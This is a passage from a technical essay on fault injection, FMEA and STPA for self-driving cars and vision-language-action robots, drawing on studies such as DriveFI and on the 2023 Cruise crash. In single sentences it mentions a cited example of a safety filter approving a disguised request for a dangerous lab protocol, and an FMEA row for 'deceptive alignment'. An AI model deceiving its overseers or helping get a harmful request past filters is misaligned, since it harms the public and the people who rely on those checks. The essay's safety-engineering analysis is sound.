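Published toolkits now include some of these details. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers faults with up to four severity levels and schedules them in bursts of consecutive images, with fault-free images before and after. It allows at most one fault per image, so a team would have to modify it to make two faults overlap in the same sensor.

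### The cost of 90,000 runs

For the example vehicle, suppose the team tests 30 failure modes in 100 scenarios, with ten start times and three durations. The number of runs is

30 × 100 × 10 × 3 = 90,000.

At one minute per run, this takes 1,500 hours. Pairs of failures cost much more.

| What the team injects | Runs | Time on one computer | Time on 100 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 single failures | 90,000 | 1,500 hours | 15 hours |
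| 375 pairs, with both failures starting and ending together | 1,125,000 | About two years | About eight days |
| 375 pairs, with a separate start time and duration for each failure | 33,750,000 | About 64 years | About eight months |

Only the last row covers cases in which the radar fails half a second after the camera. The budget also allows only one size per fault. One minute is optimistic for a detailed simulation.

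Injecting a fault at only one start time would save most of the work, but it might miss a failure that occurs only at other times. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) used language models to write test cases for a simulated car and compared each run with a fault-free one. The car tolerated a delayed signal from one sensor in the first 120 seconds of the drive. Between 175 and 375 seconds, the same delay made the engine speed deviate enough to violate the car's safety requirements.

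When a test connects the vehicle's own hardware to a simulator, each set of hardware runs one test at a time, so renting more computers does not speed up testing. *FaultGene* (2026) addresses this by using a language model to help choose the tests, which reduced the total time from 440 hours to 203. Success rates differed from those in ADDT, an earlier evaluation, but the scenarios ranked in the same order of robustness as sensors dropped more data, with following another vehicle the most robust and overtaking the most sensitive. The results are good enough for choosing which FMEA rows to examine first, but not for filling in a rate.

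### What a campaign without collisions proves

Suppose a team injects one fault n times and no run ends in a collision. If each run has a probability p of a collision, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, the collision rate is therefore no higher than about 3/n. In the example, each failure mode gets 100 × 10 × 3 = 3,000 runs, so a clean result would leave a rate of up to one in 1,000.

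The approximation is poor for small numbers of runs. Joy ran each fault five times at each intensity, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and drawn at random from the conditions the claim covers. A grid of scenarios, start times and durations satisfies neither assumption. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 3,000 runs amount to 100 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3%. Repeating a run with the same seed in a deterministic simulator adds no information. The grid also gives a motorway at noon the same weight as a dark residential street, whatever share of the vehicle's driving each represents.

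The formula for clean runs is a special case of the binomial model, which assumes a constant probability. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* warns that such a model may fit only at first and that engineers need to recheck its preconditions as they gather data. If a fleet expands to a snowy city, for example, engineers should not simply add the new runs to the old ones.

Even with random sampling, 3/n is an upper bound only on the chance of a collision once the fault is present. The team has to multiply this bound by how often the fault occurs to bound the collision rate on the road. If the tracker loses a pedestrian for two seconds once in 10,000 hours, and at most one such loss in 1,000 ends in a collision, the rate is at most one collision in 10 million hours.

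### Camera failures in a simulated town

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, combined a conventional FMEA with fault injection. They listed how the lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor of a vehicle's front camera could each spoil the picture. They gave no risk ratings because they had no credible data for them, and ran experiments to help provide that data.

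In one experiment, they applied 130 versions of these failures to recorded road images and ran six object detectors on the altered images. Most scratches and dirt had little effect on detection. Removing the colour filter reduced the four single-camera detectors' average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, from nearly 90% to below 10%.

They then injected 17 of the failures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where a learned agent drove through a town using only one camera. The agent attempted 150 routes with no failure injected and the same 150 with each of the 17 failures, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. A run ended when the vehicle arrived, collided or ran out of time.

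The agent collided four times without any failure, five times with one dead pixel and six times with faint stripes across the image. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so it would be wrong to enter "collision" as the effect of a dead pixel. All four collisions without a failure occurred on the longest routes. The 50 runs without a failure on straight roads had no collisions, but by the bound above, the collision rate there could still be as high as about 6%.

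With a completely black image, the agent still finished some straight routes because it kept driving and nothing was in the way. Some other failures made the vehicle stop permanently. Those runs count as unsuccessful but not as collisions, so ranking the failures by success gives a different order from ranking them by collisions. The FMEA therefore needs separate effect classes for collisions and permanent stops.

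Each failure affected every image in the run, so the results do not show whether one second of condensation matters, or whether it matters more in a turn, where most collisions happened. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) later added attacks and software faults in the same simulator. Both papers limit their detailed results to the agent and settings they tested.

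### AVFI and DriveFI

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) injected a wider range of faults into a learned agent in CARLA, including altered sensor data, hardware errors, delayed or lost messages, and noise in the network's weights. It also proposed measuring the time from a fault to the first traffic violation, which would help fill in the FMEA's controls column because it shows how long a monitor has to react. In the preliminary results, delaying the network's output by up to two seconds significantly increased violations per kilometre. This is unsurprising, since a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds.

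Random faults often have no effect. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) spent several weeks making 5,000 random injections into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. None caused a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of the nearest object ahead or leaving the lane. A wrong value usually lasted only until the next sensor data arrived, filters smoothed out sudden changes, and many scenes contained nothing the car could hit.

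Their tool DriveFI therefore looks for moments when a fault would matter. It calculates a safety margin,

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. With a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and a stopping distance of 16 metres, δ is 24 metres.

DriveFI starts from a recording of a fault-free drive. At each recorded moment, it replaces one value in the software, such as the throttle setting, and predicts how the vehicle will be moving one step later. It makes this prediction with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability estimates whose links follow the flow of data through the driving software. Jha and colleagues trained the network on normal drives and on drives with random faults. If δ was positive before the change but is zero or negative for the predicted motion, DriveFI lists the fault for full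 simulation.

Each drive had 2,400 moments and 41 types of fault, or 98,400 possible injections. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days. DriveFI searched three drives with Baidu's software in under four hours and selected 561 faults, of which 460 (82%) caused a hazard in simulation. They all fell in 68 of the 7,200 moments. Typical moments were when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the vehicle had just started to brake. A team could use those moments as start times in its own campaign.

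The reported speed-up of 3,690 times covers only the search. Simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, which reduces the overall speed-up to several hundred times.

The experiment shows that DriveFI finds hazards, but some of its advantage over random injection probably comes from the choice of faults. The three drives had 295,200 possible faults between them, and at least one in about 640 was hazardous. If the 5,000 random injections had come from the same list, about eight should have caused a hazard. None did, which suggests that many were milder faults. In one of the random campaigns, 2,400 injections altered bits in the processor that ran NVIDIA's software, whereas the search used Baidu's software.

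Jha and colleagues also could not count the hazards DriveFI missed, because that would have taken the 615 days for each drive. DriveFI's prediction covers only one time step, so it may miss faults whose harm develops slowly, such as a position estimate that drifts a few centimetres at a time.

### What guided search gives up

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) instead took its injection triggers from a hazard analysis of the whole system. An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. For instance, if a one-second omission reduces the margin to ten metres, the search tries a longer omission or a closer pedestrian. The search that EMPERROR made possible for planners worked similarly, and *FATE-VLA* (2026) applies failure-aware test generation to robots.

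These methods find failures without estimating how common they are. DriveFI's 82% is the share of selected faults that caused a hazard, so it does not belong in an occurrence column. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the 3/n upper bound on failure probability does not apply to runs the search selected.

Methods for estimating rare events recover the frequency by recording how much the search distorted the sample. Suppose pedestrians are half hidden in 3% of encounters, but the team uses such encounters in half of its 1,000 runs. Each collision in those runs then counts only 0.03/0.5 = 0.06, and each collision in the other runs counts 0.97/0.5 = 1.94. If the 500 runs with half-hidden pedestrians produce 20 collisions and the rest produce none, the estimated rate is

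20 × 0.06 / 1,000 = 0.12%.

The unweighted share of collisions, 2%, would be about 17 times too high. But fully visible pedestrians make up 97% of encounters, and 500 runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.6% for them. The overall rate could therefore be several times the estimate. The weights are also only as accurate as the team's figure of 3% for the remaining encounters.

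Another method divides the path to a collision into stages. The team estimates how often the time to collision falls below two seconds, copies the simulator's state in those runs, and continues from there to see how often it falls below one second. If one run in 100 falls below two seconds, one in 20 of those falls below one second, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the collision rate is one in 20,000. The team can estimate this rate with far less simulation than 60,000 ordinary runs would take. The method requires a simulator that can save and restore its complete state, including the driving software's memory of earlier images, and enough randomness for the copies to develop differently.

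### Black and frozen cameras on robots

Researchers have recently applied fault injection to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements. Like end-to-end driving networks, these models have no object list to alter, so researchers inject faults into the cameras or the robot's body.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two failure modes from the plain table, missing output and frozen output. It tested two models on a simulated arm with one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist. Faults began either at the start of the task or after the gripper closed. The table shows results for the model π0.5, with 150 attempts for each fault and start time.

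| Camera and fault | Success, fault from the start | Success, fault after gripping | Another object moved, fault from the start | A joint exceeded its speed limit, fault from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95.3% | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 66.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 6.7% | 39.3% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 77.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
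| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 69.3% | 42.7% | 38.0% |

A frozen image is much more dangerous than a black one, although a team that measured only task success might record both as the same failure. With a frozen image, the robot's commands were nearly normal for the first 20 steps, then diverged as the image became outdated. The fault's start time matters just as much. A wrist camera that froze at the start made every attempt fail, but when it froze after the robot had gripped the object, more than two-thirds of attempts succeeded.

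Blackouts can still be worse than freezes for a particular effect. When the wrist camera went black after the robot had gripped an object, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 2.0% when the camera froze. A version of the model without data on the arm's own position dropped it in 28.7% of attempts after a blackout. An FMEA for this robot would need to list dropped objects, fast movements and contact with other things as separate effects.

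Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, injected faults into the arm itself. Locking one of its seven joints reduced the average success of π0.5 from 96.6% to 48.4%. This average is of little use in an FMEA because success ranged from 0% to 87% depending on the joint. A locked joint can make a task impossible, but average success also fell to between 55% and 61% with higher friction, which leaves every position within reach.

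In another experiment, Jo and colleagues locked one of the robot's joints and later released it. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the robot completed the task afterwards, because the arm had reached positions from which the model could not recover. A team should therefore continue each run after the fault ends.

Joy's study ran a language model and a fixed program on identical tasks to separate the effects of the planner from those of physical faults. Under delays, slipping grips and unreachable targets, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 attempts. For this one simple task, a team could change the planner and reuse its findings on the effects of physical faults. When Joy corrupted the text of the plan, the language model failed all 15 attempts, while the fixed program completed all 15 because it sent no text that Joy could corrupt.

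The choice of scenario can matter as much as the choice of fault. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to conditions such as the camera angle or the robot's starting position, even though no component had failed. If a team injects faults only in the standard set-up, its fault-free runs will overstate how well the robot performs.

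### Simulators and realistic faults

A simulation can only produce effects that its scenarios allow. None of the drives that Jha and colleagues used for DriveFI had a vehicle behind the test vehicle, so sudden braking for a ghost object could never lead to a rear-end collision, which is the main danger in the ghost row of the interface table. A team that copied "no hazard" into that row would only be recording the absence of a following vehicle in the test.

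Simulated images are another source of error. A learned detector may respond differently to a rendered street than to a real one, so injecting rain into simulated images adds the inaccuracy of the rain to that of the street. A team can avoid this by altering the object list instead, as *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes, but then it learns nothing about how the detector responds to rain.

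Suh and colleagues are among the few to have repeated part of a simulated campaign on real hardware. They gave a different arm a simple task and ran ten trials per fault, with the fault present from the start. As in simulation, wrist-camera faults were worse than scene-camera faults, and no trial with a wrist-camera fault succeeded. But when the scene camera's image was black, the real robot succeeded in nine of ten trials, compared with 23% of attempts in the table above. A frozen scene image also did not consistently push the real joints towards their limits, as it had in simulation. Because the robots and tasks differed, the gap cannot be attributed to the simulator alone. Still, the results support using simulation to rank faults more than they support using its percentages.

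The injected faults also have to resemble real ones. In *FaultGene*, flipped bits generally did less harm in the perception software than in the planning software, and they did the most harm in the control software. This ranking does not justify lowering the severity of a missed pedestrian, because a random bit error often disappears with the next image, whereas a detector's misses tend to come in runs. Jo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in robots, where random noise in the commands led to quite different arm movements from a locked joint. Training a model to withstand this noise did not make it more robust to joint faults on average.

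The injected faults are more realistic when the team replays errors from real recordings or generates them with a model of the detector's mistakes. The grid of 90,000 runs also pairs a missed pedestrian with bright noon as often as with night, so the team has to weight each run by how often the detector misses pedestrians in that run's conditions.

When a simulated effect differs from the one in the FMEA table, either could be wrong. Bombarda and colleagues reviewed their e-bike results with an engineer and with experts on the simulation software. The unexpected effects led to improvements in both the model and the design. A team should therefore find out why the effects differ before changing the table.

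### Results after retraining

Engineers often retrain a model after a bad result, which can make its other results out of date. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with one camera blacked out in 20% of the training samples. Success with a frozen scene camera rose from 2.7% to 53.0%, though training had included no frozen images. In a version of the model without data on the arm's position, training on wrist-camera blackouts reduced the share of time steps with excessive joint speeds from 2.93% to 0.39% when that camera froze. But the share of steps in which the robot touched something other than its target rose from 5.91% to 9.98%, which a team would have missed if it had repeated only the test that prompted the retraining.

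Controls that leave the model unchanged can have similar side effects. Suh and colleagues also replaced the model's internal representation of a black scene image with an average from normal images. This raised the success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot moved another object from 6.7% to 13.3%. The robot had moved less when given a black image, and Suh and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the average as a valid view and acted on it.

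After retraining, the quickest check is to repeat the faults that caused hazards before, which would take about two days for a list as long as DriveFI's. This shows whether the old weaknesses remain, but the new model may have weaknesses at other moments, so the team also needs a new search and a new random sample. A sample of 3,000 runs for each of the 30 failure modes again means 90,000 runs. On 100 computers, these take 15 hours at one minute per run, or less than six days at DriveFI's nine minutes, which is short enough to repeat after every retraining. The 33.75 million runs for pairs with separate start times would take about eight months on the same computers even at one minute each, and the company may well retrain the model again before they finish.

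## Checking the extended analyses against accidents and other methods

Two teams that analyse the same system should produce roughly the same table. If they don't, at least one table lacks hazards that the other team found. A change in the table after retraining may also be due to a change of analysts rather than to the new model.

In 2009, two teams at hospitals in the same English health trust each wrote an FMEA for the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both divided the process into five main steps. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the scores differed so much that the teams would have tackled different failures first.

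The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it found the same share of all failures, there were about 147 in total. The two lists together contained 83, so about 64 were on neither. At that rate, three teams would find 71% of the failures and five would find 87%. The true number missed is probably higher, because obvious failures tend to appear on every list, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

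*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type in the reports, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. A functional FMEA would probably have included omitted doses, because applying the guide word "omission" to "give the dose" immediately produces that failure mode.

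The teams' probability scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure, but the reports are a poor standard for judging the scores. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which reporting systems detected only about 6% of the adverse events found by a review of patient records. So an incident report can show that the analysis is missing a row, but a row with no matching reports may still be needed.

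Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, report much better agreement between two teams of pharmacists in Sri Lanka. The teams listed 48 and 42 failure modes, and 69 of these 90 entries were common to both. The paper's table has only 24 shared rows, presumably because some entries were merged. These teams were less independent than the English ones, because all the pharmacists worked in the same department and had attended the same safety workshop, and one researcher led both teams' discussions. The two Sri Lankan teams still scored some shared failures very differently. For example, one team gave writing the wrong dose or frequency on a label a risk priority number of 36, and the other gave it 6.

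The length of a failure mode table is a poor measure of its completeness. *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a review of 163 studies, found between one and 388 failure modes per study. Time pressure also affects which failures people list. In the radiotherapy seminar described in *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, the groups had little time for discussion and mostly listed common failures from routine practice. A hurried team will probably leave out rare combinations of failures first.

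### FMEA and STPA on the same system

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the main alternative to FMEA for analysing interaction hazards. Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller (software, a person or an organisation) sends commands and receives feedback. They then ask how each command could be unsafe and why the controller might give it.

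Analysts consider four kinds of unsafe command. For the planner's command to brake in the example vehicle, they might be these.

| Unsafe command | Example | Nearest row in an extended FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A pedestrian is in the path and the planner does not brake | Omission |
| Given when unsafe | The road ahead is clear and another car is close behind | Commission |
| Given too early or too late | The planner allows for 0.2 seconds of delay, but the real delay is 0.5 | Late, although every component meets its specification |
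| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner releases the brakes when the pedestrian disappears from the list | No guide word of its own, though a missing object is an interface row |

The categories closely resemble the guide words of a functional FMEA. The more important difference is in how the teams search for causes. An FMEA team looks for what might have failed, while an STPA team also asks whether the controller's model of the situation was wrong. That question leads fairly directly to the planner's assumption about delay.

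According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), STPA's creators say it takes less time than older methods and finds more causal scenarios. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver or applies the brakes when a crash is likely, and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. They concluded, however, that the two methods gave similar results.

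This is only one case study of one system. If the FMEA analysts knew the earlier STPA results, they may have found hazards they would otherwise have missed. A difference between two lists would also be hard to interpret, because two teams using the same method in the English hospital study shared only a third of their failures. A comparison with one team per method therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team.

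*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, a close relative of functional FMEA. It compares the methods by their procedures, how they treat interactions between parts of a system, and the safety requirements they produce. Better requirements are an advantage, but they don't show that a method would have predicted more accidents.

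No published head-to-head test of FMEA and STPA on learned components seems to exist, so the case for STPA rests mostly on reasoning. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) presents STPA as a way to find "unsafe interactions between correctly functioning components". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly argues that events in the system around an AI model can create hazards, even when researchers cannot explain what happens inside the model. Both arguments are sound, but an interface FMEA also covers some of these hazards.

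Touzet and colleagues' examples for the two methods show how much the methods overlap. In their STPA example, which concerns the release of a language model, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late. In FMEA terms, this is a commission by the filter and a late response by a person, so it would fit in one cell of a double-failure matrix.

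The number of cases also grows in STPA, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework* warns that the growth can be exponential. With four kinds of unsafe command for each command, the number of entries grows linearly, so 20 commands make 80 entries. The number rises much faster when analysts add conditions and causes. If they consider each entry under eight combinations of night, rain and occlusion, with five possible causes for each combination, the 80 entries become 3,200.

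*From Silos to Systems* (2024) raises a different difficulty with STPA, which works backwards from losses and so needs people to agree first on what counts as unsafe. Engineers have traditionally used it where that agreement exists, as with plane crashes, but for many AI systems it doesn't. STPA also depends on a drawing of the system, so it is no better than an interface matrix at including channels that agents have created for themselves.

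### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two documents that Cruise had commissioned, a law firm's report and a technical root-cause analysis. The technical analysis identified no hardware or software failure. It is heavily redacted in places, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible.

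The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a traffic light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She was in the taxi's lane for 2.6 seconds, during which the taxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned component predicted that she would leave the lane before the taxi arrived. She did, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The taxi's forecasts of her path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision, but its software did not check for collisions between other road users.

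The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi's tracking became intermittent. When she entered its lane, she was 6.6 metres ahead and the taxi was travelling at about 30 km/h. If the taxi had braked at once, it would have avoided her, but it sent its first braking command about half a second later and had barely slowed when it hit her. A front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped.

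The software had wrongly identified a side impact. One-twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a further crash. It dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h, with her legs visible to a side camera throughout. It might have continued for as much as 30 metres, but one wheel spun against her body, and the software reacted to the abnormal motion by slowing the taxi to a stop.

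The table compares these steps with the extended analyses. The last column is a judgement about a team working before the accident.

| Step | Analysis that could hold a row | Would a team have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates towards a person because of a forecast | Functional: the forecast is wrong and she stays in the lane | Very likely, although this forecast was right |
| Ignores a likely collision in the next lane | Functional, but only if predicting such collisions is a listed function | Unlikely |
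| Loses track of her after the first impact | Interface: missing object or flickering class | Very likely, though probably with another cause |
| Sends the braking command half a second late | Functional: late; simulated: a short omission with a person close ahead | Likely |
| Identifies a side impact | Functional: wrong value from the collision detector | Likely, but perhaps with a low severity |
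| Pulls over with her underneath | Pair: lost pedestrian and wrong impact type | The matrix creates the cell, but the correct effect is easy to miss |
| Keeps going while a wheel spins | Simulated: motion after a collision | Unlikely |
| Moves before remote staff can assess the scene | Use-related: staff cannot stop the vehicle in time | Only if stopping it is on their list of tasks |

The interface row for the lost pedestrian is the best result for the extensions, because the team would not have had to imagine the Nissan to write it. They only needed to ask what the planner does when a person disappears from the list. They would have found that it treats the person as gone, though someone who was a few metres away a second ago is almost certainly still nearby. As with the Tempe crash, an analyst needs to know how the receiving software works to fill in that effect.

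The two failures in the sixth row were more likely to occur together than if they had been independent. Koopman reports that the collision detector relied on tracking just before the impact, when the taxi's own body largely hid the pedestrian from its laser sensors. An error in the map also contributed to the taxi's decision to move, so even an analysis of pairs of failures would not have described the whole event.

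A typical simulation would have ended too early to show the further injuries the taxi caused in the seven seconds after it first stopped. In Ceccarelli and Secci's experiments with camera failures, for example, each run stopped at the first collision, which is reasonable for counting crashes. Capturing the later injuries would have required continuing the run and using a simulator that can represent a person under a vehicle.

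STPA has a clear advantage in analysing the pull-over. An FMEA is likely to list pulling over in the controls column, as the response to some other failure, and nobody analyses how the controls in that column could themselves fail. In an STPA, pulling over is a command, so analysts have to ask when giving it would be unsafe. A plausible answer is after a collision, when someone may be under the vehicle. An FMEA team could get the same benefit by giving every automatic control its own functional rows.

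STPA can also include the people who run the service. Cruise's remote staff saw and heard the collision within seconds, but the company first classified it as minor. Its crisis team did not establish until 3:45 the next morning that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. An interface FMEA could include the message between the remote staff and the crisis team, but only if the analysts defined the system to include the company as well as the vehicle.

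### Guarding against hindsight

After reading an accident report, an analyst can easily find a row for each step of the accident. A complete matrix contains every pair of failures in its list, so it will contain the right pair for any accident that two of those failures cause. The example vehicle has 375 pairs of failures in different components. To credit the method with predicting an accident, an analyst would have to show that the team would have recognised the dangerous pair among them and acted on it.

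Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They made these comments after the accident, when they had reason to defend the design, so the comments are weak evidence of what they would have written in a table beforehand. Koopman advises that developers' views about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

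A team also would not have needed to foresee a hit-and-run driver to write a more general row, such as "the vehicle starts to move while a person is against it or under it". The same situation could have arisen if someone had fallen beside a parked taxi, or if the pedestrian had run back across the taxi's path, which is Koopman's example of how she could have entered its lane without the first collision. A team could quite possibly have written this row, and the obvious control is to wait for remote staff after any impact. But Cruise had faced heavy criticism for taxis that stopped and blocked traffic, so a team might have rejected that control even after writing the row.

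A fair test would use teams that have not heard of the accident. Researchers could give them the design documents from before the accident, then count the rows that match it and the rows that do not. The Cruise case is now too well known for this, at least among people who work on driverless cars, but companies have records of many less famous incidents. Several teams should use each method, because Shebl and colleagues found differences between teams.

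### Harm with no failed component

The technical report's finding of no hardware or software failure at Cruise depends on a narrow meaning of "failure". The taxi lost track of a person and misjudged an impact, both of which are failures in a functional FMEA. Software in which every rule does what its programmers intended is a harder case.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, searched for hazardous behaviour in the planner of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. The planner is programmed rather than learned, and applies different rules in each driving scene, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign. The researchers combined 30 changes of scene with different movements of one other vehicle to make 712 starting scenarios, then varied these in a guided search.

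The search ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. The planner failed a test if the car collided, stayed still too long or did not complete its task. At most 113 of the 520 behaviours were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck, failed to stop in an emergency or did not reach the right place.

One cause involved a distance of eight centimetres. Before a lane change, the planner checks that the centres of the two lanes are no further apart than half the width of each lane plus a margin of 0.3 metres:

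3.5/2 + 3.5/2 + 0.3 = 3.8 metres.

On one road in the simulator, the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart. The planner therefore ruled out the lane change, and the car stopped before reaching its destination without giving the driver a reason. Kim and colleagues call this a configuration error because the limit did not suit the road, although the sensors and calculations were correct.

Another cause was the combination of two rules that would each be harmless alone. At a stop sign, the planner places an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only the rules for the stop-sign scene can remove it. If the car has to find a new route after its front has crossed the stop line, the planner clears its history and classifies the car as following a lane. The wall therefore stays, and the car never moves again.

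Defenders of FMEA can say that a wide enough definition of failure mode covers all of this. If a failure is any departure from what people need from the system, then "the planner does not change lane when the route requires it" is an ordinary omission. Touzet and colleagues use about as wide a definition when they enter "deceptive alignment occurs" in a row of their table.

In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) used a definition of single failure wide enough to include road or weather conditions outside the vehicle's design limits. The vehicle follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a motorway with nobody on board. They combined its operating modes and malfunctions with descriptions of the scene, and added scenes in which nothing malfunctions but the conditions are outside those limits.

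The analysis by Bagschik and colleagues covers a vehicle in weather it was not designed for, but it produces many cases. Even with only two or three values for most features, their scene descriptions allow up to 1,152 combinations before malfunctions are added. To keep the analysis relevant, they removed cases with several failures and cases that combined a failure with a breach of the vehicle's design limits. This filter would have removed the Cruise accident if a pedestrian being struck by another car and thrown under the vehicle counts as outside those limits.

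But this defence requires the analyst to know the hazard before writing the row. "Does not change lane" is easy to write but doesn't lead to any action. The useful entry is the cause, "lane centres more than 3.8 metres apart", which only someone who had already compared that limit with real roads would enter. Four of the 15 causes were purely missing or incomplete software functions, such as a way out when a stopped car blocks the lane near a junction. A list of existing functions would not prompt anyone to add those causes.

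The reply is right about finding hazards, though the defence is right about recording them. The reply's criticism also applies to STPA. STPA analysts would write "lane change not given when needed" just as easily and would have the same difficulty finding the eight centimetres. They would be more likely to notice that the driver gets no explanation, because every control loop they draw includes feedback.

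An interface FMEA is a more practical way to find the cause. The planner relies on the map, and an analyst who recorded that dependence would have to state the assumption that neighbouring lane centres are at most 3.8 metres apart. A short program could then check every pair of neighbouring lanes in the map and list the exceptions, without anyone having to imagine a particular road. The stop-sign case is less suited to this check because it depends on the order of events, which requires a model checker or a search like Kim and colleagues'.

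Their search was also incomplete. The tests executed 63% of the decisions in the parts of the planner they measured, and every test had only one other vehicle. But once they had found a cause, they could read the rule responsible. They corrected four of the 15 causes, and the problems disappeared without apparent side effects. A learned planner might also refuse to change lane on some roads, but it would contain no 3.8-metre limit that an engineer could read, compare with a map or correct. The team would know only which tests had failed, and would have to test more roads to find the pattern.
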